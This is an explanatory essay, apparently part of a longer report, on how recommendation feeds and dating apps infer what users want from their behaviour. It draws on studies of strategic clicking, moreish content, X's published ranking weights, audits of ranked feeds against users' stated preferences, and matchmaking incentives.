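Limiting the number of roses makes a stated preference more credible without requiring anyone to rank everybody. The design probably wouldn't work if roses were unlimited, or if people could buy as many as they liked, since a rose would then reflect the sender's budget more than his interest. A rose can also convey only what the sender believes he wants. Lee and Niederle measured whether people accepted dates, so their results don't show whether the dates that followed were any better.

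### Clicking with the algorithm in mind

Users of feeds can misstate their preferences without answering any questions. Suppose hearing one sentimental ballad after a bad day is worth 1 point to Joan. She has noticed that if she plays one to the end, her music service adds five more to her week, each of which annoys her by half a point. Playing the ballad is worth 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 points overall, so she skips a song she would have liked to hear, and the service records that she dislikes it.

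Cen, Ilyas and Madry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, model users who choose their responses partly to influence later recommendations. They found that this can help the platform when its interests are close enough to the user's and its algorithm stays the same. For instance, if Joan wants more jazz, she might "like" every jazz track she hears, including the mediocre ones. The service soon learns to play jazz and she listens more, which benefits them both.

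Her behavior becomes a problem when the platform uses her data for something else. In her log, she appears to love mediocre jazz and hate ballads because she was managing one particular algorithm. If engineers train a new algorithm on the log, or use it to decide which artists to promote, they will be working from distorted evidence. More data of the same kind won't help, because the distortion is systematic and won't average out. Cen and colleagues also doubt that a platform can fix the problem just by waiting before it uses new data, since a patient user will still care about the eventual effect.

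This is a more basic problem for revealed preference than carelessness or impulse. Joan chose consistently and knew what she was doing. But she was choosing between a ballad followed by a week of ballads and no ballads at all, while the service recorded a choice between one song and the next. Her choice does reveal a preference, but interpreting it correctly requires knowing what she expected the algorithm to do.

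*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) used a custom-built music player to test whether people act strategically to shape their recommendations. The study varied what participants were told about the algorithm and how much their actions would affect later recommendations, and concluded that strategic behaviour is common. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they did the same on real platforms. Some said they ignored content they liked to avoid being recommended too much of it.

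The survey figure needs some caution because the participants had just taken part in an experiment about recommendation algorithms, which may have made them more aware of the habit or readier to claim it. Someone who had avoided a video for this reason only once could also say yes, so the figure doesn't show what share of clicks are strategic. Even a small share could matter for subjects where people most want to control their feeds, such as a diet they have given up or an ex they want to forget.

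Cen and colleagues propose "trustworthy algorithms", which give users no reason to act strategically and guarantee them a minimum benefit. They suggest two steps towards this. A platform could offer several algorithms, so that Joan could switch to one for bad days without affecting her usual recommendations. It could also let her state what she wants directly, for example with a button that plays a song without adding more like it. She would then have less need to choose her clicks for their effect on her recommendations, and the clicks would be better evidence of what she enjoys. But she would have to believe that the button worked, and the Israeli applicants kept misreporting their preferences even after the organisers truthfully assured them that they had no need to.

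## When is behaviour a worse guide than what people say?

Clicks can mislead a platform even when nobody is trying to influence its algorithm. People often keep scrolling after they have stopped enjoying it, and many will say so if asked. A platform that looked only at their behaviour would conclude that they wanted more. Most of the evidence concerns phones and films, and much of it depends on the assumption that people's calm judgement reflects what they want better than their impulses do.

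### A platform that wants to help

The platform in the feed model of Kleinberg and colleagues sincerely wants to help. They call the user's impulsive side system 1 and her forward-looking, reflective side system 2. Four quantities describe a session:

- v is the average value to system 2 of an item it still wants.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q, as before, is the probability that system 2 still wants more after an item.
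- p is the probability that an item pulls system 1 straight on to the next, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

A session has two phases. In the first, the user is still getting something out of the feed. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W to her. In the second, she has had enough, and each of the p/(1 − p) extra items costs her W, because she could be doing something else. Adding the two phases gives:

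session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

System 2 decides whether to open the app. If it expects negative net utility, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that for Joan v is 1.5 and W is 1. The table shows what happens when the platform changes its content.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
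| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More moreish | 0.7 | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| More moreish still | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0, because she quits | 0 (−0.5 if she stayed) |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.875 | 9 | 3 |

Joan's sessions get longer when p rises to 0.7 and also when q rises to 0.875. The first change removes almost all the benefit she gets from the feed, and the second doubles that benefit. In both cases, the platform observes only the rise in engagement.

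If the platform set p to make sessions as long as possible, it would choose about 0.71. Joan would then read 7.5 items per visit and get no net benefit from them. If the content were slightly more moreish, she would quit, and the platform would see from its records only that an increasingly keen user had left without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

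Predicting behaviour more accurately wouldn't solve the problem. Kleinberg et al. (2024), in *The Inversion Problem*, give the example of a "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats in order to learn her preferences and keep the kitchen stocked. If it predicts that she will eat crisps at midnight, buys them, and records that she ate them, its prediction was correct, but she may still wish the crisps hadn't been there.

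The model simplifies by assuming that Joan can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to her, that the items don't get better or worse during a session, and that scrolling today doesn't make her want to scroll more tomorrow. These assumptions matter less for the main argument than the decision to count only system 2's satisfaction as utility.

### Why engagement works for some content

A platform controls p, q and v only indirectly, by choosing features such as the topic and length of a video. Each choice produces a combination of the three, and Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations a platform can reach its content manifold. Whether higher engagement helps users depends on the shape of this set and on which way the platform moves within it.

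Moreish content may also be more enjoyable. Suppose Joan's v rises steadily from 1.5 to 2.5 as p goes from 0 to 1, while q stays at 0.8. With no moreishness (p = 0), her net utility is 2.5. It peaks at about 4 when p is 0.55 and she reads about six items. Her sessions are longest, at nearly 12 items, when p is 0.87, but her net utility is then zero. A platform that removed all moreishness would therefore make her worse off than one that left some in, but better off than one that maximised engagement.

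Engagement can be misleading even when impulse plays no part (p = 0). Suppose Joan wants to fix a dripping tap. With clear instructional videos (v = 3, q = 0.5), she watches two on average and gains 4. With vague ones (v = 1.5, q = 0.8), she watches five on average and gains 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the most useful, it must either be more moreish than the most useful content or, like the vague videos, hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item.

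They also prove that maximising engagement is nearly ideal if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. A platform therefore has a reason to find out what kind of content it has, and its records already contain some clues. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, moreishness is a likely cause.

The platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the original example, Joan wanted five items and read six. But the platform shouldn't try to reduce this gap to zero, because someone who never opens the app has no unwanted use, and Joan reads more than one unwanted item per visit even at the peak of 4. A later section covers methods that estimate temptation more directly.

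### Autoplay, breaks and longer menus

Autoplay raises p, the probability that system 1 keeps someone watching, without changing the videos, because the next one starts before system 2 can intervene. Its effect depends on what is playing. If a platform introduces autoplay and viewing of celebrity gossip rises much more than viewing of science videos, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the gossip is probably more moreish.

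An enforced break does the opposite. In the model, it is an item with little pull and little value that leaves the user's interest in the feed intact. In the example below, v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and a break replaces one item in ten. The break takes as long as an ordinary item but has no pull or value.

| Feed | Items per session, without and with breaks | Net utility, without and with breaks |
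|---|---|---|
| Very moreish (p = 0.9) | 14 and 9.8 | 1 and 5.2 |
| Hardly moreish (p = 0.1) | 5.1 and 5.7 | 9.9 and 9.3 |

Breaks help a lot on the very moreish feed because they let Joan leave once she has had enough. On the other feed she could already leave when she liked, so breaks are only a nuisance. A platform could also use breaks as a test. If many people leave as soon as one appears, they probably weren't staying because they wanted to.

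Showing more options can have a similar effect to autoplay. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of tempting system 1, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 67% with five thumbnails and 89% with ten. But a longer menu also gives system 2 better videos to choose from. Kleinberg and colleagues found that a platform seeking engagement will tend to show too many options, although they constructed a case in which it would show too few.

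### Films that people rent and put off watching

The model shows how a well-meaning platform could go wrong, but not how often people's impulses and plans conflict. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) looked for such conflicts in the records of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers kept an ordered list of films they wanted, held up to three at a time, and paid no late fees. They added films to the list for future viewing and decided on the evening itself which disc to play.

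The researchers scored films on a scale from "want" (enjoyable now) to "should" (worthwhile in the long term). They had ratings of 500 films from 145 Americans and used details such as genre and age to estimate scores for the rest of the catalogue. *Kokoda Frontline*, a documentary about the Second World War, had the highest "should" score.

Over four months in 2006, 4,474 customers rented 101,545 DVDs. They kept a film about 2% longer for each standard deviation closer it was to the "should" end of the scale, or roughly a quarter of a day on an average 12-day rental. The same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

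Milkman and colleagues also examined 11,964 pairs of films that customers had rented one after the other. When the first film was the worthier of the two, customers returned the pair in reverse order 13.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% when it wasn't. The true difference may be larger, since some customers must have watched the first film before the second arrived, so they couldn't choose which to watch first.

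Joan could have good reasons to keep a documentary longer. She might love it, or be saving it for an evening when she is in the mood. Milkman and colleagues argue against these explanations because customers who had rented more films showed less of this tendency, and people have no reason to unlearn a sensible habit. That is some evidence of a self-control problem, but experienced customers may also have got better at picking documentaries they would want to watch soon.

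The researchers also surveyed 121 people who said they had returned films in reverse order. About 65% said the "want" film was more appealing when the time came, and 31% said they were saving the other one. People are often wrong about why they chose something, and finding a film more appealing on the night doesn't mean they thought they had chosen badly.

The list and the returns both record behaviour, so the study compares two revealed preferences. A service that learned from the list would recommend slightly more documentaries than one that learned from how quickly customers returned discs. The study doesn't show which recommendations would have pleased customers more, and the differences are small enough that either record would give much the same picture of most people's tastes.

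### Rushed and unhurried choices

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's hasty choices are more prejudiced than their careful ones, and whether an algorithm would learn the difference. In their first experiment, 981 people chose four films from a list of recommendations. Each recommendation came from a stranger with a randomly assigned name that suggested a race and gender. The researchers told one group it had only five minutes and showed it a clock counting down in milliseconds. They told the other group it had 15 minutes, which was plenty.

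Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if its recommender seemed to belong to their own group. For rushed participants, the difference was 3.1 points. Agan and colleagues then trained one algorithm on each set of choices. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked films recommended by a person's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, and the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

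A second experiment with 753 white men didn't reproduce the result in people's choices. The men favoured their own group by 0.5 points when rushed and 0.8 when unhurried, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The algorithms still favoured the men's own group, by 3.3 places after learning from rushed choices and 1.9 after learning from unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages out much of the noise in individual choices, and that ranking can magnify small differences. But an algorithm can turn a chance pattern in its training data into a consistent ranking, so these rankings are weak evidence that haste caused the bias.

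The first experiment may also have been too small to establish a difference of 1.7 points between the groups. Agan et al. (2025) registered a larger set of experiments, also under the title *Automating Automaticity*, with 1,600 people in each comparison. They calculated that they could reliably detect a difference of 2.1 points or more in each comparison. They also planned a one-minute version of the rushed condition, because they didn't know how much time pressure would make people choose automatically.

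The 2023 paper also includes an audit of Facebook. Interviewers watched 662 American users go through their News Feeds and asked them to rate how much they wanted to see each friend's post. Among posts that users rated equally, Facebook ranked those from friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places. The researchers detected no bias in People You May Know, the feature that suggests new friends. Users said they thought more carefully about whom to add as a friend than about which posts to respond to, so the pattern fits the theory that algorithms learn more prejudice from hasty behaviour.

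But the two features differ in many other ways, and nobody outside Facebook knows exactly how they work. Users might also have overstated their interest in posts from people of other races to look unprejudiced. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about race, and that the same dishonesty should have produced an apparent bias in People You May Know. The first reply is fairly convincing, but the second is weaker because interviewers asked how familiar each suggested friend was, and people have little reason to flatter themselves when answering that.

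The choices of 104 of these users suggest that a feed may add to a bias its users already have. Friends of the user's own race wrote about 45% of the ten posts users said they most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten Facebook showed them, and 60% of the last ten they had liked or commented on. If the algorithm learns from those likes and comments, it may favour the same friends even more.

### Limits that people set on their own phones

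How people respond to offers of restraint is stronger evidence that they regret some of their behaviour. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers let a random subset of participants set a daily limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and participants who reached a limit usually couldn't override it immediately.

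Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, but 78% of those who had the option set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits into the final weeks. Access to the limits reduced use of these apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks of access. Someone who only wanted to sound disciplined could have complained about her phone in a survey without setting a limit.

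Allcott and colleagues separately paid some participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still down by 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and by 12 in the three weeks after that. They conclude that using these apps is partly a habit, so using them more today increases the desire to use them later. A log of someone's behaviour therefore also reflects the effect of what they did in previous weeks, an effect the feed model leaves out.

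They combine the two results to estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spent on these apps, or 48 minutes a day. They measured the 22-minute reduction, but the 31% depends on a model of how habits build up and fade. The estimate also comes from volunteers who answered advertisements during the first months of the coronavirus pandemic. A policy brief from The Hamilton Project (2026) repeats the figure as "about one-third", but it relies on the same 2020 experiment, and feeds have changed since then.

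If the estimate is roughly right, people would still spend about two-thirds of that time on these apps even if they had no self-control problems. Behaviour and reflective preference may therefore agree for most of this use. A platform that ignored behaviour completely would discard useful information about what people enjoy along with the misleading information.

People without usage limits underestimated their future use by about 4%. This gives some support to the feed model's assumption that users can roughly predict their own use. It also suggests that many people can foresee their lapses fairly well but still don't prevent them, so more accurate information about screen time might not help much.

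### Is the reflective self right?

Someone who doesn't assume that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones could interpret the same records differently. Perhaps Joan likes scrolling and feels guilty about it because other people disapprove. She would then be better off with less guilt, and the platform's original interpretation of her behaviour would have been correct.

Survey answers can express an ideal that a person doesn't want to live by. Joan may say that she wants more foreign news because she admires people who follow it. If the platform then filled her feed with reports on foreign elections, she might get bored and leave. Her answer would still have been sincere, because she does wish she enjoyed them. Asking people about particular posts, as the Twitter audit in the next section did, makes this kind of answer less likely than asking what they want in general.

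A viewer's plans can also be the mistake. When she orders a documentary on Sunday, she doesn't yet know how tired she will be on Thursday, when she picks a comedy instead. Choosing calmly is an advantage when strong feelings would distort the choice, but it can be a disadvantage when she is planning an evening on which she will be tired.

Prejudice is different, because Joan could reasonably object to a feed that favoured friends of her own race even if she enjoyed their posts slightly more. Her objection would be about how she wants to treat people, so evidence about her enjoyment wouldn't settle it. But people also have strong reasons to give a respectable answer when asked about prejudice. Agan and colleagues accept that no one can be certain of a person's true preferences, and that people may say only what they think an interviewer wants to hear.

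One way to tell a real wish from an ideal is to see whether people will give something up for it and still stand by that decision after living with it. The phone limits pass this test fairly well, since most people kept them for weeks. However, $4.20 for three weeks is only 20 cents a day, and the surveys had encouraged participants to set limits that matched their stated ideals. Allcott and colleagues think fewer people would have cut down if they had been given only the tool.

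People seem to have sincerely wanted to use their phones less. Both the limits and the payments reduced signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone for longer than intended. The people who received payments also reported better concentration, but the researchers found no clear change in their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression within a few weeks.

If neither what people do nor what they say is always a reliable guide, a designer has to decide when to overrule their behaviour. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) describe this as a dilemma. Leaving people alone respects their choices but does little about their mistakes. Nudging, or steering people towards an option without forbidding the others, can correct mistakes but requires the designer to assume that the same behaviour is good for everyone.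 They propose that algorithms act as "thought partners" that help each person work out their own view. Phone limits are a simpler way to avoid part of the dilemma, because each person decides how much use is too much.

How far a dating app should trust what users say depends on what it asks them. Earlier evidence suggests that Joan's description of her ideal man would be a poor guide to whom she will like, and spending a calm evening revising it might not help much. She is probably a better judge of whether she wants to spend two hours a night swiping, since she has done it many times and knows how she feels afterwards. The phone experiment didn't single out dating apps, so applying its results to them is an extrapolation. But an app could reasonably trust her about how long she wants to swipe while treating her stated age limit with suspicion.

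## What do platforms optimise, and how far is it from what users value?

Most large feeds rank posts by how likely a user is to respond to them. In research on X, formerly Twitter, users said they valued posts in the ranked feed barely more than the latest posts from accounts they followed, and they valued its political posts less. Dating services have a more direct conflict of interest, because they can lose a customer whenever they find someone a partner.

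### The weights Twitter published in 2023

As the first section explained, a feed's ranking score is a weighted sum of predicted actions, so the ranking depends heavily on the weights. In spring 2023 Twitter released much of its ranking code and published the weights separately. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, no major social media platform had published its ranking formula before.

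The table combines weights given by Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, and by Social Media Today, a trade publication.

| Predicted action | Weight | Compared with a like |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2 |
| Open the conversation and stay two minutes | 10 | 20 |
| Open the conversation and like or reply | 11 | 22 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply | 12 | 24 |
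| Reply | 13.5 | 27 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | 150 |

Suppose Twitter could show Joan either of two posts. One is a friend's photograph of his vegetable garden, which she has a 20% chance of liking and a 0.5% chance of replying to. The other is a columnist's claim that dog owners are selfish. She has a 4% chance of liking it and a 4% chance of replying, probably to tell him he is wrong. Counting only likes and replies, the scores are:

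photograph = 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.17

column = 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.04 = 0.56

Joan is five times as likely to like the photograph, but the column scores more than three times as high. If the columnist engages with one reply in four, Joan has a 1% chance of writing a reply that he engages with, which adds 75 × 0.01 = 0.75 and raises the column's score to 1.31. The photograph would come first only if a reply counted less than about 4.6 times as much as a like.

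Replies matter less across the whole feed than their weight suggests, because people reply to far fewer posts than they like. If a user likes one post in 20 and replies to one in 500, the average post gets 0.025 points from likes and 0.027 from replies. A large weight may therefore only keep a rare action from having almost no effect on the total score. But posts that are unusually likely to get a reply still gain a lot from the weight, and some of those posts start arguments.

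The formula also had a large negative weight for the chance that a user would reject a post, for instance by marking it "not interested". The Knight Institute's article presents this as a benefit, since it let people improve their feeds by marking what they didn't want. But someone who enjoys arguing with a columnist and regrets it later may never mark the columnist's posts that way.

### Does a reply mean that someone values a post?

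Li and Gao take a more favourable view of replies. They class likes and retweets as fast reactions that take one click, and replies and quotes as slow ones that take some thought. On this view, Twitter was right to give replies more weight. The flaw is that the formula adds everything up, so enough quick reactions can make up for a lack of thoughtful ones. Under the 2023 weights, raising the chance of a like by 27 percentage points adds as much to a post's score as raising the chance of a reply by one point.

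Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility and think it helps misinformation spread. Among posts about the 2024 American election with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of engagement for posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46.4% for posts linking to high-credibility sources. Li and Gao then simulated the feed with different scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. Holding back any post that the system didn't expect to draw enough replies and quotes did help.

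That rule wouldn't hold back the column about dog owners, because Joan is quite likely to reply to it. Typing an angry answer takes more effort than clicking, but it can be done without much thought. Li and Gao's results also come from a simulation and concern the credibility of sources, so they don't show that people value the posts they reply to.

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes research which found that X users were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with. A reply might therefore mean that a user found a post interesting, or that they felt compelled to object to it. The system could try to distinguish the two by analysing the reply's text, but a formula that uses only the probability of replying treats them as the same.

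### How X ranks posts now

X has released its code several more times, but the earlier of these releases revealed less about what it optimises than the 2023 formula did. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the code released in 2025 assembles a feed. That code contained 30 ranking weights, all set to zero by default, and none of the values X actually used, so outsiders could see which actions the system predicted but not how much each one counted towards a post's ranking.

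In January 2026 X released a new system built around a version of Grok, its large language model. PPC Land quotes the company as saying it removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The model learns from each user's history of likes, replies and other actions, so engineers no longer have to specify which details of a post matter. But X still combines the model's predictions in a weighted sum.

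X published weights again in August 2026. The release was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. The release left out the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules. Li and Gao report that the weight of a reply had fallen from 13.5 to 5.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives more detail but is a weaker source, a blog post whose writer went through the code with the help of AI. It says that a like still counts 0.5, which makes a reply worth ten likes, and that copying a post's link is worth 40. After adding up the score, the system multiplies it by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author. If two people follow each other, the weight of a reply to one of their original posts rises from 5 to 20.

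The table applies these rules to Joan's two posts, with the same probabilities as before.

| Rule | Photograph | Column |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 weights | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| August 2026 weights | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| August 2026 weights and adjustments, if Joan and her friend follow each other and she doesn't follow the columnist | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The column still scores higher than the photograph on the new weights alone, but the adjustments put the photograph first. They favour posts from people Joan knows, but they don't discourage arguments. If her friend had posted the remark about dog owners himself, it would have scored 0.82, about four times as much as his photograph.

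The new formula also counts the time X expects someone to spend on a post. In 2023, the Knight Institute's article praised Twitter for apparently ignoring whether people paused on a post while scrolling, since they pause on many things they would never choose to share. JOPR reports a weight of 0.004 for each expected second. If that weight applies as reported, 25 expected seconds would add 0.1 points, as much as a 20% chance of a like.

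JOPR gives predicted reports a negative weight of 234, so a 0.1% chance that Joan would report the column would wipe out its score. The weights apply to the chance that a particular user will do something. The formula doesn't count what other users have already done, so the people who concluded that one report cancels 468 likes were mistaken.

X's goals also go beyond engagement. The 2023 code quadrupled the scores of paying subscribers' posts for their followers and doubled them for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that this boost was gone by 2025, although the ranking model still received each author's subscription status and could have learned to use it. According to JOPR, the 2026 code reduces the scores of repeated posts by one author, gives some little-known authors a trial and rearranges posts to suit advertisers. Nobody outside X can confirm that it runs exactly the code it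 published.

### What users said about the posts they were shown

Even a perfect copy of the formula couldn't show whether users wanted the posts it chose. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users in February 2023, shortly before Twitter published its weights, and asked them. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and hid the page meanwhile. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed.

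Participants then saw both sets of tweets shuffled together. For each tweet, they reported the emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported which side the tweet took and whether it was hostile to their opponents or to their own side. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

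| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanted to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Political tweets were often angry even in the chronological feed, where 52% expressed anger, but ranking by engagement raised that share to 62%. It also raised the share expressing hostility between the sides from 38% to 46%. The results were similar when GPT-4, a large language model, judged the tweets' emotions and politics, which makes it less likely that readers were imagining the hostility.

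Users rated tweets from the ranked feed slightly higher overall, so the algorithm was not simply working against them, but the gain of 0.06 standard deviations was very small. If ratings followed a bell curve, a user would prefer a tweet from the ranked feed to one from the chronological feed about 52% of the time. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so users seemed to prefer it when judged by their behaviour, even though their ratings of the tweets were close to indifferent.

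In the two-system model, content that is harder to stop reading would produce this pattern. A more innocent explanation is that the ranked feed might save people from missing things, or offer enough variety to keep them interested for longer even if they don't value each tweet more. Participants answered questions about one tweet at a time, so the audit could have missed such benefits.

The lower rating for political tweets is better evidence of a conflict, but users may have disliked the hostility or just disliked hearing from their opponents. The other side's tweets made up 16% of political tweets in the ranked feed and 11% in the chronological one, so ranking by engagement exposed people to more opposing views, often in an unpleasant form.

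### Ranking by what users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more. They kept the ten tweets with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. Tweets in this feed expressed less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than those in the ranked feed, and readers felt happier.

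Most of the political improvement came from removing tweets by users' opponents. Users saw less abuse of their own party but about as much abuse of the other. Their feelings about the two sides did not differ detectably from those under the engagement feed. When the researchers broke ties against tweets hostile to users' opponents, they reduced that hostility without filling the feed with tweets from users' own side.

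Agan and colleagues' audit of Facebook had found the opposite. Friends of the user's own race were more prominent in the feed than among the posts users said they most wanted, whereas on Twitter users' stated preferences favoured their own political group. Many people would be ashamed to prefer friends of their own race but see nothing wrong with preferring their own party. Asking users what they want can therefore reduce biases they are ashamed of, but those they accept will remain or grow.

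In the re-ranking experiment, each user rated only about 20 tweets, roughly half of them picked by Twitter's engagement algorithm. If none of the 20 was a polite tweet from the other side, the user could not ask for one. A platform with thousands of candidates might find some. Milli and colleagues also planned this part of the analysis only after registering their main hypotheses, so it is more tentative than the comparison of the two real feeds.

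The audit captured Twitter at one point in time. The algorithm may have changed what people wrote and whom they followed long before the study, in which case the chronological feed already contained some of its effects. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than American Twitter users in a 2020 survey. They also had to answer questions about every tweet, including those they would normally have scrolled past.

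### Has the gap closed since 2023?

Later studies suggest that X's ranked feed still differs from what users say they care about. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared X's For You feed, which an algorithm ranks, with its chronological Following feed. For left-leaning users, toxic posts were 80% more common in the ranked feed and polarising posts 37% more common. For right-leaning users, the difference in toxic posts was not significant. An average over all users would hide this difference between the groups. The comparison measures only what the feeds contained, so it can't show whether anyone valued the posts.

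In research described by Stanford HAI, Epstein, Bernstein and their co-authors surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, then scored the posts in each person's two feeds on the same scale. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in the For You feed than posts that agreed with them.

Stanford HAI's article adds that the feed drifts further from people's values as the algorithm gets better at interpreting their behaviour. Establishing this would take repeated measurements of the same feed as the algorithm improved, not a comparison of two feeds. Values are also only a rough guide to what someone wants to read. A person may care a great deal about tradition and still prefer jokes to posts about it.

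In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants could choose which values their feeds should promote. The order of posts in the resulting feeds was uncorrelated with the order in their engagement feeds. Participants may still have valued the engagement feeds, where the strongest values were pleasure and stimulation, which people often seek from social media. Someone setting up a feed may be thinking about the person she would like to be, as with the survey answers about foreign news in the last section.

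### From single posts to wellbeing

None of these studies measured whether engagement ranking makes people's lives worse. The Twitter audit came closest by asking how each tweet made people feel. Readers reported more happiness with the ranked feed, but also more anger, anxiety and sadness, with anger rising the most. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, on the theory that people return to sites that make them feel good.

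Momentary anger may have little lasting effect. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess and others, which found that Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms had no significant effect over periods of up to three months on how hostile people felt towards the other political side. The phone experiment in the last section likewise detected no clear change in people's happiness or life satisfaction.

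Such experiments could miss effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes. If writers learn from engagement ranking that insults reach more people, one person who switches to a chronological feed will still read the insults. When other people use a product, it is also harder to infer from someone's behaviour that she is glad the product exists.

Suppose Joan's friends arrange everything on one social network. Leaving it would save her time she values at $10 a month, but she would miss invitations she values at $15, so she stays. If all her friends left too, they would arrange things some other way, and she would keep both the time and the invitations. Her continued use shows that she prefers being on the network to being the only one off it, but not that she is better off than if the network had never existed. Predicting her clicks, however accurately, would not show that either.

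To learn about this, a researcher would have to ask Joan how much she would need to be paid to quit the platform on her own, and how much if everyone she knew quit too. Studies that pay individuals to give up a platform answer only the first question. They can also underestimate the benefit of a change that affects everyone, because participants lose touch with friends who still use the platform.

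### When success removes a customer

Dating recommenders mostly aim for mutual likes or replies. The companies that run them usually make money from subscriptions, and a subscriber who finds a partner normally stops paying. Bad matching could therefore keep some people subscribed for longer, but it could also make others give up in frustration. Whether it is profitable depends on which effect is larger.

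Suppose a service charges $20 a month. Each month, a subscriber leaves with a partner with probability s and gives up with probability d. She pays for 1/(s + d) months on average, so:

revenue per subscriber = 20/(s + d)

The chance that she eventually leaves with a partner is s/(s + d). The rates in the table are invented.

| Service | s | d | Months paid | Revenue | Leave with a partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
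| Good matching | 10% | 5% | 6.7 | $133 | 67% |
| Worse matching, patient users | 5% | 7% | 8.3 | $167 | 42% |
| Worse matching, impatient users | 5% | 15% | 5 | $100 | 25% |
| Good matching, less frustration | 10% | 2% | 8.3 | $167 | 83% |

A matchmaking service earns more from worse matching when it reduces the share of users who leave because they found a partner by more than it increases the share who give up. With patient users, the share who leave with a partner falls by five percentage points and the share who give up rises by only two, so the service earns an extra $33 per user. With impatient users, the share who give up rises by ten points and worse matching loses the service money. Users are more likely to be patient if they have few alternatives or blame themselves for their lack of success.

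The second and fourth services earn the same amount from each subscriber and keep her for the same length of time, but the fourth finds partners for twice as many people. A company that judges a new feature by how long people subscribe can't tell which of the two services it is coming to resemble. Its matching could get worse without anyone intending it, much as a feed can become harder to stop using when its designers are only trying to please people.

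Reputation gives a service a reason to match people well. Suppose each person who leaves with a partner brings in r new subscribers on average, who behave the same way and bring in others. Total revenue from one original subscriber is then the figure in the table divided by 1 − r × s/(s + d). Good matching and worse matching with patient users both earn $222 when r is 0.6, and good matching earns more when r is higher. If disappointed users also warn their friends away, the break-even value of r is lower.

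People may also pay more for a service that works. In the example, a service with good matching would earn as much as one with worse matching and patient users if it could charge $25 a month instead of $20. The L.A. Times reported in 2026 that Grindr, a dating app for LGBTQ+ people, was testing a subscription with personalised recommendations and predictions of likely matches. Grindr's chief product officer said some users were willing to pay $350 a month because it saved them time. This suggests that some daters will pay for better matching, or for the promise of it. But they can't easily check whether a service has found them the best people available, which weakens its incentive to match them well.

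Charging differently changes a platform's incentive but doesn't remove it. Known, a San Francisco dating start-up that uses an AI matchmaker, charges for each date. Its chief executive, Celeste Amadon, told the L.A. Times that this gives the company a reason to find matches people want to meet. One user's experience supports this, since she turned down the match Known found for her partly because she didn't want to pay $15 to meet someone who wasn't her type.

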